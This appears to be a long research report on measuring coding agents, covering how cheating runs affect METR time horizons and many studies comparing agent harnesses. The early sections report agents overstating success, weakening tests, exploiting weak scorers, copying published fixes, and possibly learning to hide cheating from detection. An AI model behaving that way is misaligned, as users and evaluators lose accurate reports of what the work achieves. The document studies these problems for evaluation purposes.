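People who use Claude Code or Codex on their own projects usually have no hidden scorer for the agent to exploit. The closest equivalent is the project's own tests. An agent can write code that passes them without doing what the user wanted, then report that the work is done. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, a research group, which found that agents often overstated their success or weakened checks in real coding sessions. Nearly 2% of the sessions involved flagrant or highly consequential cases.

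METR's standard method counts cheating runs as failures. This comes closest to the judgment of a user who checks the work carefully, since that user would reject a false success. The method is harsher than everyday use in one respect, because a user can send the work back and ask for a proper solution, but METR's run has already ended. It may still be too lenient overall. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when scoring covers the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, so a user may reject honest work that passes every test.

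**Counting cheating as success** measures how often an agent passes the checks. This is the success rate a customer sees if they accept everything that passes their tests. If those tests were as easy to cheat as METR's scorers, at least 16 of every 100 results the customer accepted on tasks longer than eight hours would be false successes. The 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't measure how much useful work the model can finish.

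If evaluators discard runs in which the agent cheated, the resulting time horizon could help estimate what the model can do when it works honestly, provided that enough long tasks remain. But it would overstate how reliably the agent delivers work, because a customer has already paid for a run in which the agent cheated and still has to notice the problem.

Whether a user would object also depends on how the agent cheated. SWE-Bench Pro is supposed to test whether an agent can solve the problem itself, so copying a published fix defeats its purpose. But a developer with a broken program may be happy with the same fix, as long as it works and the licence allows its use. An agent that looks worse after an audit of its benchmark runs could therefore be just as useful to that developer.

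The three scoring rules would give more similar horizons if agents cheated less. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice also found almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most tested environments, but the model exploited a weak scorer on a modified TerminalBench task.

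A low rate of detected cheating could also mean that models have become better at hiding it. METR wrote in June that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Undetected cheating counts as success under METR's standard method, so better concealment would lengthen the published horizon without making the agent more useful.

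## Controlled comparisons of harnesses on agent benchmarks

METR's main comparison of commercial harnesses with its own covered only two models. Other researchers have run many more models in two or more harnesses, mainly on benchmarks without human completion times. They report gaps between harnesses for a single model that range from less than one percentage point to nearly 48. The largest gaps come from comparing a harness made for the benchmark with a generic one. The gap between mature harnesses is usually under ten points.

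### The largest gaps

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project, runs models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web navigation and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares specialised harnesses with a "generalist" that uses the same prompts and tools for every benchmark. One comparison used SWE-bench Verified Mini, 50 tasks in which the agent fixes a reported problem in an open-source Python project. SWE-agent, a harness with its own commands for editing code, beat the generalist in 11 of 12 runs.

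Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give the sizes of the largest gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist agent. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. They cite Kapoor and colleagues (2025) for all three models, but that paper doesn't include Sonnet 4.5 among its nine models, so at least the Sonnet figures must come from later HAL results.

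HAL ran most combinations only once, but a 34-point gap is 17 tasks out of 50, too many to attribute to luck. GPT-5's 12% probably reflects a problem with the generalist harness more than a limit of the model. About nine in ten SWE-bench Verified tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, and METR's curve for GPT-5 predicts that it would succeed on roughly three-quarters of half-hour tasks.

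Kapoor and colleagues found many such problems in transcripts from three other benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In one case, the benchmark required agents to return a blank if they couldn't find the answer, while the harness required them to return an answer anyway and set a flag. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

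A second HAL comparison has a smaller gap. According to HAL's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*, the model reproduced 44% of the research papers in CORE-Bench Hard with a specialised harness and 29% with the generalist one, a difference of seven tasks out of 45. The two runs cost $92 and $88, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also collected cases from companies and other researchers:

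| Benchmark and model | Change of harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | The standard SEAL harness → Claude Code | 45.9% → 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 | SWE-agent → xAI's own harness | 58.6% → 72–75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, one fixed model | New prompts, checks and supporting code | 52.8% → 66.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | Automatic improvement of the harness | 69.7% → 77.0% |
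| Tasks at the software company Vercel | 15 tools → 2 tools | 80% → 100% |

These cases show that a harness can matter a lot, but they are a poor guide to how much it usually matters. Several come from companies describing improvements to their own products, and companies are unlikely to publish harness work that didn't raise their scores. Epoch AI's monitoring is less exposed to this problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote it as finding differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

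They also ran their own experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three models, three harnesses and two runs of each combination. The bare harness did not compress the transcript, retry failed tool calls or check the agent's work. The middle harness compressed the transcript and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked each step and could return the agent to an earlier state.

Moving from the bare harness to the full one raised success by 8.5 points for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 and by 13 points for GLM-5.1. The three models were at most 5 points apart within any one harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take this as support for their view that the harness often influences performance more than the model does.

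However, the design makes that result likely, because they chose three models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard and made the harnesses differ sharply. Moving from the middle harness to the full one, which is closer to choosing between two real products, raised scores by 1.5 to 9 points. They also count six reversals in the ranking of two models, out of nine possible, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run out of 200.

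In the transcripts, agents using the bare harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of their 50 steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that hadn't tested anything. The middle harness solved more tasks than the bare one and used 28% to 49% fewer tokens.

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, reports a similar result. Moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to the DSH harness raised its score by 11 points, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.4. Switching models within a harness changed the score by 5 to 6 points.

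### Gaps between mature harnesses

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three widely used open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. It kept the instructions nearly identical and gave every run 15 minutes.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: success | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: success | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
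| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the largest difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so even that difference is barely distinguishable from zero. The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent. The 38% success rate for Goose with MiniMax means 19 solved tasks, but the breakdown of failures lists 17.

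The fortyfold difference in tokens looks too large. Goose's total for Qwen averages about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent that rereads its transcript at every turn is unlikely to use so few, so Goose's count may leave out much of the rereading. Vats and Golev also say that differences in token accounting probably explain part of the gap.

Harnesses with similar averages also differed by kind of task. OpenHands-SDK succeeded on 69% of attempts to write a program from scratch, compared with 38% each for Goose and OpenCode, but it did worse than both on machine learning tasks. There were only eight tasks of each kind, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

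A much larger test found equally small gaps between harnesses for two of its three models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, leaving 642. It then ran three open-weight models in mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode, with 50 minutes per task. mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

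| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explained. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Another 0.4% came from particular models doing better in particular harnesses.

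Even an important harness effect explains little of the variation in pass-or-fail results, so a share of 0.3% is not necessarily negligible. Suppose half of all runs use a harness with a 50% success rate and half use one with a 65% success rate. By the earlier conversion, that gap roughly doubles a time horizon, yet the harness would explain only 2.3% of the variation. Shares of variance also exaggerate the ratio between two effects, because they depend on squared differences. The model's share was nine times the harness's, so the typical difference between models was about three times the typical difference between harnesses.

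None of these factors explains the remaining 65% of the variation. Each combination made one counted attempt at each task, so Dan and colleagues couldn't separate luck from the effect of a harness suiting some tasks and not others. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks only in mini-swe-agent and 21 others only in Pi. Those 36 differences nearly cancel in the average, but a user whose work resembles one of the two groups could notice them.

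Claude Code also has only a modest lead in Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*, which lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 86.8% on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code and 83.4% in OpenCode.

### How noise can pass for a harness effect

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in all four harnesses supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes records in a database. Each model-harness pair attempted the same 15 retail tasks once.

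| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score varied by 0.267 between harnesses, and the models' ranking changed too. GPT-4o tied with Haiku with the tool-calling harness, tied with Sonnet with Act, and came last with ReAct. A reader who saw this table alone might conclude that the harness matters more than the model.

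The researchers then reran Sonnet in the tool-calling harness with the same settings, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That change of 0.133 came from two tasks and is as large as many of the gaps between harnesses. None of the three models showed a significant difference between its best and worst harness.

Run-to-run variation matters more when comparing the best of several harnesses with the worst. If two outcomes in 15 typically change between identical runs, the best and worst of four equally good harnesses would differ by about 0.14 on average. That could account for half or more of the spread for each model. The estimate is rough because it uses a single rerun.

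Some of the effect is probably real. ReAct had the lowest score for all three models. If the four harnesses were equally good, the same one would score lowest for all three only about one time in 16. This is τ-bench's own version of ReAct, so the result doesn't carry over to METR's. Repeating each run several times, on more tasks, would settle whether the effect is real.

### Why the studies disagree

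Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of harnesses. HAL's generalist and the bare harness of Zhang, Xu and colleagues lack features that help with the tasks. Dan and colleagues, and Vats and Golev, compared finished products that let the model read files, run commands and react to errors. METR's ReAct and Triframe are also mature, so these studies are the most similar to METR's, and their results agree with its finding of no clear difference between its harnesses and the commercial ones.

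**Time and step limits** can widen the gap between harnesses. In *DeltaScience*, leaving out runs that hit the time limit reduced the harness effect from 11 points to 8.6. Vats and Golev capped Goose and OpenHands-SDK at 40 turns, but OpenCode had no such cap. A tight token budget could also erase mini-swe-agent's small lead, because Kimi K3 needed 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

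Internet access can inflate a harness's score by letting the model copy published solutions. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference lowers its score by nearly 16 points, so a harness with web access could appear to beat one without it by that much. For their own comparison, they blocked all network access except the connection to the model.

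A harness effect can also be hard to detect when scores are near perfect. Inkling, the weakest of the three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, had a 7.5-point spread across harnesses, compared with 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, but this may be because Inkling had more room to improve.

### From benchmark points to hours

The table applies the earlier formula to four of these gaps, using the β of 0.86 from the worked example and Claude Opus 4.6's flatter β of 0.59.

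| Comparison | Success rate | Growth in horizon, β = 0.86 | Growth in horizon, β = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose → OpenCode | 48% → 50% | 1.10× | 1.15× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SEAL → Claude Code | 45.9% → 55.4% | 1.6× | 1.9× |
| Kimi K3, Pi → OpenCode | 96.0% → 97.7% | 1.9× | 2.6× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, generalist → SWE-agent | 34% → 68% | 5.2× | 11× |

With β at 0.86, Qwen's two-point gain would lengthen a two-hour horizon by about 12 minutes, and Sonnet 4.5's 34-point gain would lengthen a 23-minute horizon to two hours.

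The result for Opus 4.5 is useful because METR tested the same model. The 1.6-fold increase with Claude Code falls within the range that METR's comparison with ReAct could not rule out, even if shared samples halved the noise. The two findings are therefore compatible, especially since SEAL and ReAct are different harnesses.

Kimi K3's 1.7-point gain nearly doubles its horizon because it removes over 40% of the failures. However, this was the only significant difference among the six comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and six tests would produce at least one significant difference by chance about a quarter of the time. When success rates are near 100%, a few odd tasks can change the horizon by many hours.

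All these figures are rough, because fitting β requires human completion times, and Terminal-Bench Pro and SWE-Bench Pro V2 supply none for these comparisons. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into time bands. Of the 100 tasks that Zhang, Xu and colleagues used, 39 would take under 15 minutes, 52 between 15 minutes and an hour, eight between one and four hours, and one more than four hours. Nine tasks above an hour are too few to show whether a harness effect grows or shrinks on longer work. The figures are also averages over whole benchmarks, for which the formula tends to understate the change in horizon.

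### One harness, the best harness or every combination

Running every model in the same harness is the simplest way to compare models. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the three leading models all ran in mini-SWE-agent and scored between 96.2% and 97.0%, so the differences can't be due to one company's better harness. A shared harness also takes less work to maintain than several separate ones, and an evaluator who learns its faults can account for them in every result.

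When models are compared on a shared harness, one may do badly only because the harness doesn't suit it. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one web-browsing harness, Browser-Use, and OpenAI models with another, SeeAct, so an evaluator who used only one of them would have favoured one company's models.

A fixed harness can also hide differences between models by doing much of the task for them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found an extreme case in their own ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results. With this harness, seven models submitted identical data on one task and all got full marks for accuracy. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.

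Using **each model's best harness** comes closer to what a customer can get and to the upper limit that matters for safety. Dan and colleagues do roughly this in their main results, running most Claude models in Claude Code and most GPT models in Codex. But a higher score may then come from either the model or the harness, and some models get more tuning than others. These problems are worse for a model trained to work in one particular harness.

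Picking the best harness after seeing the results also partly selects for luck. With τ-bench's 15 tasks and the noise estimated above, the best of four equally good harnesses would score about 0.07 too high on average. METR largely avoids this by choosing the harness on its separate development set.

Testing every model in every harness can separate the contributions of the two. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used HAL's data to work out when this is worth the cost. They measured the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that no luck or irrelevant variation affects the order. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, adding tasks can raise reliability no higher than

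M / (M + I/n)

M is the variance between models that persists across harnesses. I is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and n is the number of harnesses tested. If M and I are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four, however many tasks the benchmark has.

On HAL's nine benchmarks, rankings of model-and-harness pairs had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84, and even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would have raised it by at most 0.10. The lowest value, 0.15, was for Online Mind2Web, the benchmark on which Claude and OpenAI models did better with different harnesses. These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses and none had more than three, but they explain why a leaderboard can rank model-and-harness pairs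 reliably without ranking the models themselves reliably.

Testing every model in every harness would be expensive. METR makes roughly 1,000 runs to measure one horizon, so eight models in four harnesses would take about 32,000. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest a minimum of two models in two harnesses, with the tasks and limits held constant. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, also runs each model-harness pair repeatedly to distinguish random variation between runs from a real advantage of pairing a particular model with a particular harness.

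Someone deciding whether to use Opus 4.5 in Claude Code needs only a good measurement of that pair. Measuring what the product itself contributes requires more comparisons. Full measurements of Opus 4.5 in Triframe and GPT-5 in ReAct would give METR's February comparison every combination of the two models and METR's two harnesses, for roughly 2,000 more runs. They would show how much switching between METR's own harnesses changes each model's horizon, which is the natural baseline for judging any gain from Claude Code or Codex.

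## When the harness matters most

Swapping one mature coding harness for another usually changes a model's results about as much as rerunning the same harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most comparisons don't do. On the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that take a person more than an hour, rerunning the same setup typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also typically changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

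Some experiments nevertheless find gaps of 10 to 30 points between harnesses. Researchers can trace most of these gaps to a cause in the transcripts, such as a full context window or a tool format the model keeps getting wrong. Whether a published horizon applies to someone's project depends partly on how often these problems occur there.

### Running out of context

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two settings of a single harness. In the control setting, the model rereads the whole conversation at every step, and the run ends when the conversation no longer fits in the context window, even if the fix is half written. The other setting adds three kinds of rules:

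1. Once the prompt fills half the window, the harness shortens old tool results, such as file contents and test logs. The four newest stay whole. Older ones keep only their beginning and end, and the amount they keep halves as their age doubles.
2. If the model repeats a command that has already failed, or keeps rereading the same material without editing anything, the harness tells it to try something else.
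3. The harness corrects or blocks a few predictable mistakes, such as a test command in the wrong form.

None of these rules needs an extra model call. They also leave the task text and the model's own messages intact, so the agent can't lose its instructions the way it can when a model summarises the conversation.

Lewis measured how many tasks the agent solved and what share of the target tests it fixed. Target tests are those that fail before the repair and should pass after it. The main model was Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model.

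| Benchmark | Context window (tokens) | Target tests fixed, control → new rules | Tasks solved, control → new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 28% → 49% | 43 → 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified, same tasks | 43,008 | 54% → 60% | 76 → 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, same tasks | 262,144 | about 69% in both | 102 → 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 15% → 33% | 31 → 72 |
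| SWE-bench Pro, same tasks | 262,144 | about 45% in both | 101 → 99 |
| FeatureBench, 183 tasks | 47,104 | 11% → 20% | 2 → 3 |
| FeatureBench, same tasks | 262,144 | 24% → 31% | 5 → 5 |

With the smallest context window, the new rules helped about as much as doubling the window did. Under the earlier formula with β at 0.86, going from 43 solved tasks to 72 would make a time horizon about 2.5 times as long. The horizon would increase by about 35% with a 43,008-token window and would not increase with a 262,144-token window.

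The rules helped mainly by letting the agent keep working. Many control runs filled the context window before the model had finished reading the code, while agents with the new rules took twice as many steps in total. A control that compacted its transcript, as Claude Code does, would have lost fewer runs to a full window. The 2.5-fold figure is therefore too high an estimate of the effect of switching between two commercial products.

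FeatureBench is the exception, because the share of target tests fixed still rose with the largest window. The rules against stalling could explain the rise, but Lewis didn't test them separately, and the two FeatureBench settings came from different versions of the software. Three other open-weight models also improved with the smallest window, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

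A context window of 20,480 tokens is very small. Liu and Han counted 16,600 tokens in Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone. But a task with ten times as much text fills a similar share of a 200,000-token window.

Running out of context doesn't always change whether an agent succeeds. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 mini-swe-agent runs in Liu and Han's test overflowed the context window, while Claude Code and OpenCode, which compact the transcript, each lost at most one run to overflow. Most of the overflows happened on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses.

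Compaction can even lower an agent's score. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added features to mini-swe-agent one at a time and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent writes a program from scratch to match the behaviour of an existing one. Compression lowered the score by 4.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and debugging details that the agents needed later.

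These agents probably had unused context space. Without compression, they read an average of about 38,000 and 71,000 tokens per step, far below the 350,000-token budget that Hu and colleagues set for the compression feature. The feature also replaced any very long output with a short preview, which could remove details even when there was plenty of space. Lewis's harness shortened nothing until the context window was half full, which may be why shortening did no visible harm in large windows.

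### Stalled and interrupted runs

A single harness rule about repeated commands can determine whether a small model produces any output. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses, including their own, Mingbird. Their smallest model often omitted the quotation marks around a folder name containing a space, got an error, and repeated the command until its context was full. Mingbird interrupts such loops and resets the context. When Wang and Huang removed that rule, the model's average score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model left no output files on eight of 18 tasks.

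OpenHands also detects repeated failures, but it responds by ending the run instead of giving the model a chance to correct the mistake. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 55 runs that ended this way, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 kept requesting a file edit without supplying the new text. On one task, Kimi had finished designing a solution, but OpenHands ended the run after Kimi made the same malformed request four times, before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

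Similarly, Pi's shell has no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs in the same study got stuck on a final command that never returned.

Harnesses also differ in what they do when a model's reply exceeds the maximum length. Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In Liu and Han's test of Qwen3.8-27B on 445 mostly shorter tasks, 34 OpenCode runs ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode's success rate was about 8 percentage points below Claude Code's, which corresponds to a horizon about 40% shorter. Cut-off replies probably explain only part of this gap. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, an increase that could be due to chance.

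METR tries to remove these failures before measuring a model's time horizon, but a customer who connects a new model to an existing harness may not discover them until a long run fails. A customer who is watching the run, however, can stop a hung command.

### How well a model suits a harness

Some large gaps appear only with particular pairings of model and harness. In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 67 multilingual office tasks, such as contract reviews and production reports. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex. These grades include partial credit, so they aren't success rates and can't be converted into hours.

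Each figure comes from the best of three runs. Taking the best grade on each task across all three narrows the gap to 0.927 against 0.786. So Opus 4.8 could do better in Codex on some tasks than in its best run there, but not consistently.

Opus 4.7 also did much better in Claude Code than in Codex, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same in both and slightly higher in a third harness. The best result in Codex came from GLM-5.2, which is not an OpenAI model. Anthropic's models may suit Anthropic's product, but these results don't show a similar fit between OpenAI's models and Codex.

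*Finding the Right Fit* includes newer models and a harder set of 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | OpenHands | Pi | Its maker's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 30% | 49% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 60% | 56% (Codex) |

Claude would rank ahead of GPT in an evaluation that used only OpenHands, but far behind it in one that used only Pi. With β at 0.86, Claude's time horizon would be 3.7 times as long in OpenHands as in Pi, while GPT's would be 1.7 times as long in Pi as in OpenHands. This may be partly because GPT-6 Astra sets time limits on most of its own commands, so it can work without a default limit.

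Claude Code gave Opus 5 its highest score on two of the study's three benchmarks, while Codex didn't give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any. Most of the differences between each product and the best alternative are too small to trust. Liu and Han calculated that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Still, the makers' products did well without reliably scoring highest, which fits METR's finding that they have no clear advantage.

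Claude's poor result in Pi doesn't mean that Claude models are generally sensitive to the harness. Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 longer tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode. They also found that, with Opus 5, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its shell, or using a release from a year earlier each changed the total by at most one task.

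That year-old release probably predates the November 2025 update to Claude Code that many users credited with a sudden, large improvement. If Opus 5 does nearly as well in the old release as in the newer one, the improvement those users noticed probably came more from the models than from the harness, at least for bug fixes. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the newer version.

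The gaps are wider when harnesses work in fundamentally different ways. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compared six harnesses, including Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of repair steps instead of letting the model choose commands. Wang and Huang report that one lightweight model's success rate varied by up to 44 points between these harnesses. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) finds that some large gaps coincide with differences in whether the model starts acting at all.

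The same paper finds that a Qwen model solved nearly equal numbers of issues in two harnesses, but the issues it solved differed substantially. Each harness may suit certain tasks, or the difference may be luck. Liu and Han's reruns suggest luck. Among tasks on which two harnesses gave different results in both of two rounds, the same harness did better both times on five, and the better harness changed on seven. The 36 tasks that GLM-5.3 solved in either mini-swe-agent or Pi but not both may therefore be weak evidence of which harness suits which work.

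### Training a model inside a harness

A developer can improve the fit by training the model in the harness it will use. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and four unmodified coding harnesses. Training in Codex, for example, works like this:

1. The model attempts a task 16 times in Codex, while a program between the model and the harness records every token.
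2. The project's tests mark each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. Training makes the model's tokens from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely.

The recorded tokens include every tool call and the final submission. The model therefore learns Codex's formats and rules along with whatever it learns about fixing bugs. After training on 293 tasks, Xu and colleagues tested each trained model on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in:

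| Harness | Before training | After training | Growth in horizon, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 13× |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 1.3× |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 1.03× |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 1.4× |

The gains range from 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own makers, to 22.6 in Codex. Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain to Codex's unfamiliar tool format, handling of context and way of submitting a fix. Before this training, the model solved about a third of the tasks in other harnesses, so it clearly already had some ability to fix bugs. Much of the 13-fold increase in Codex therefore comes from learning to use that harness. After training in Codex, the model still did worse there than it did in Claude Code without the training.

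Xu and colleagues tested each trained model only in its own training harness, so their results don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to another. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. Training can apparently make a model more dependent on its harness as well as better at using it.

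Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on attempts from four harnesses at once. Average success rose by only 0.5 to 0.8 points in those harnesses and did not rise significantly in a fifth that was not used in training. Success rates still differed by 7 points between the best and worst of the four harnesses. However, the models solved only 2% to 9% of the tasks, depending on the harness, and learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Xu and colleagues had their model make new attempts as it learned, which may be more effective.

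A model trained on varied harnesses can still perform better in some than in others. Le and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developer varied the harness during training. In *Finding the Right Fit*, however, Kimi's average score on a set of professional workflows ranged from 39 to 55 out of 100 across harnesses, the widest spread of the five models.

Training inside a commercial harness is practical for larger models too. *LEGO-RL* (2026), from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trains a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in three coding harnesses without changing how they work. If a company trains its flagship model mostly in its own product, a test in METR's ReAct could understate how well the model works for customers. The small-model results probably exaggerate this risk, because a frontier model can usually pick up a new tool format from its description. For example, GPT-6 Astra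 did about as well in Pi as in Codex.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

A stronger model should need less help from its harness, because it is more likely to detect when it is repeating itself or hasn't finished. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Mingbird* that a harness for small models has to provide control that large models provide for themselves. In their tests, a two-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 in Mingbird and 0.27 in the best of three other harnesses. Across those three, 53 of its 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes.

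Hu and colleagues found some evidence for this pattern in larger models. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, switching from mini-swe-agent to OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate by 13.6 points and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 5.5. When these success rates are converted to time horizons with the earlier formula, the horizon grows 1.9-fold for the weaker model and 1.3-fold for the stronger one, so the smaller gain isn't just a result of higher scores leaving less room for improvement.

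They then ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-swe-agent and OpenCode on 300 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the middle ones most and made little difference to the weakest or the strongest. These trends are uncertain because Liu and Han needed 445 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and the decline among Qwen models amounts to about ten tasks.

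Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks in *Harness-Bench*. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76. But those scores include partial credit, while time horizons count only complete successes. The share of tasks completed in full still varied between harnesses by 9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, and by 13.5 for GLM-5.3. If identical reruns change 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's test, the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would differ by about 4 points by chance, which leaves a sizeable gap even for strong models.

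Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on open-ended projects, where only the stronger models benefited from OpenCode. They used ProgramBench and GitTaskBench, where an agent has to work out how to use an existing code repository to complete a broader task. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models scored 7 to 9 points higher in OpenCode or Claude Code than in mini-swe-agent.

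Component tests suggest that file tools and task-specific subagents made the difference. Tools for reading and editing files added 3.5 to 4.6 points. Subagents for studying the original program, comparing outputs and reviewing the submission added 4.5 to 5.9, while subagents with general software roles lowered the score. The useful subagents helped the main agent decide how much to investigate before writing code. On one task, the agent in mini-swe-agent tried the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the added features, it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%.

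Wang and Huang discuss a study by Starace that also contradicts the view that better models depend less on the harness. Starace predicted this pattern before testing five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. At the harder level, however, the most capable model gained the most from the harness.

Wang and Huang's experiment with small models can't settle the question. The smallest models couldn't follow mini-swe-agent's reply format, so it scored near the bottom and its gap to the best harness widened as models got larger. With the largest model, Mingbird and another harness both got full marks on eight of the 18 tasks, which hid any difference between them on those tasks. Wang and Huang estimate that Mingbird's advantage grows by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in model size, but the 95% interval runs from a decline of 0.08 to a rise of 0.48. They also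 wrote the winning harness, the tasks and the scorer.

The two patterns are compatible if the harness's effect depends on how hard a task is for the model. A harness can't help much with tasks that are far beyond the model or easy for it. It can help more with tasks in between, where the model may have the ability it needs but lose track of a requirement or stop testing too early. Ordinary bug fixes fall in this middle range for a weak model, but a task may have to be as large as writing a whole program to do so for a strong one.

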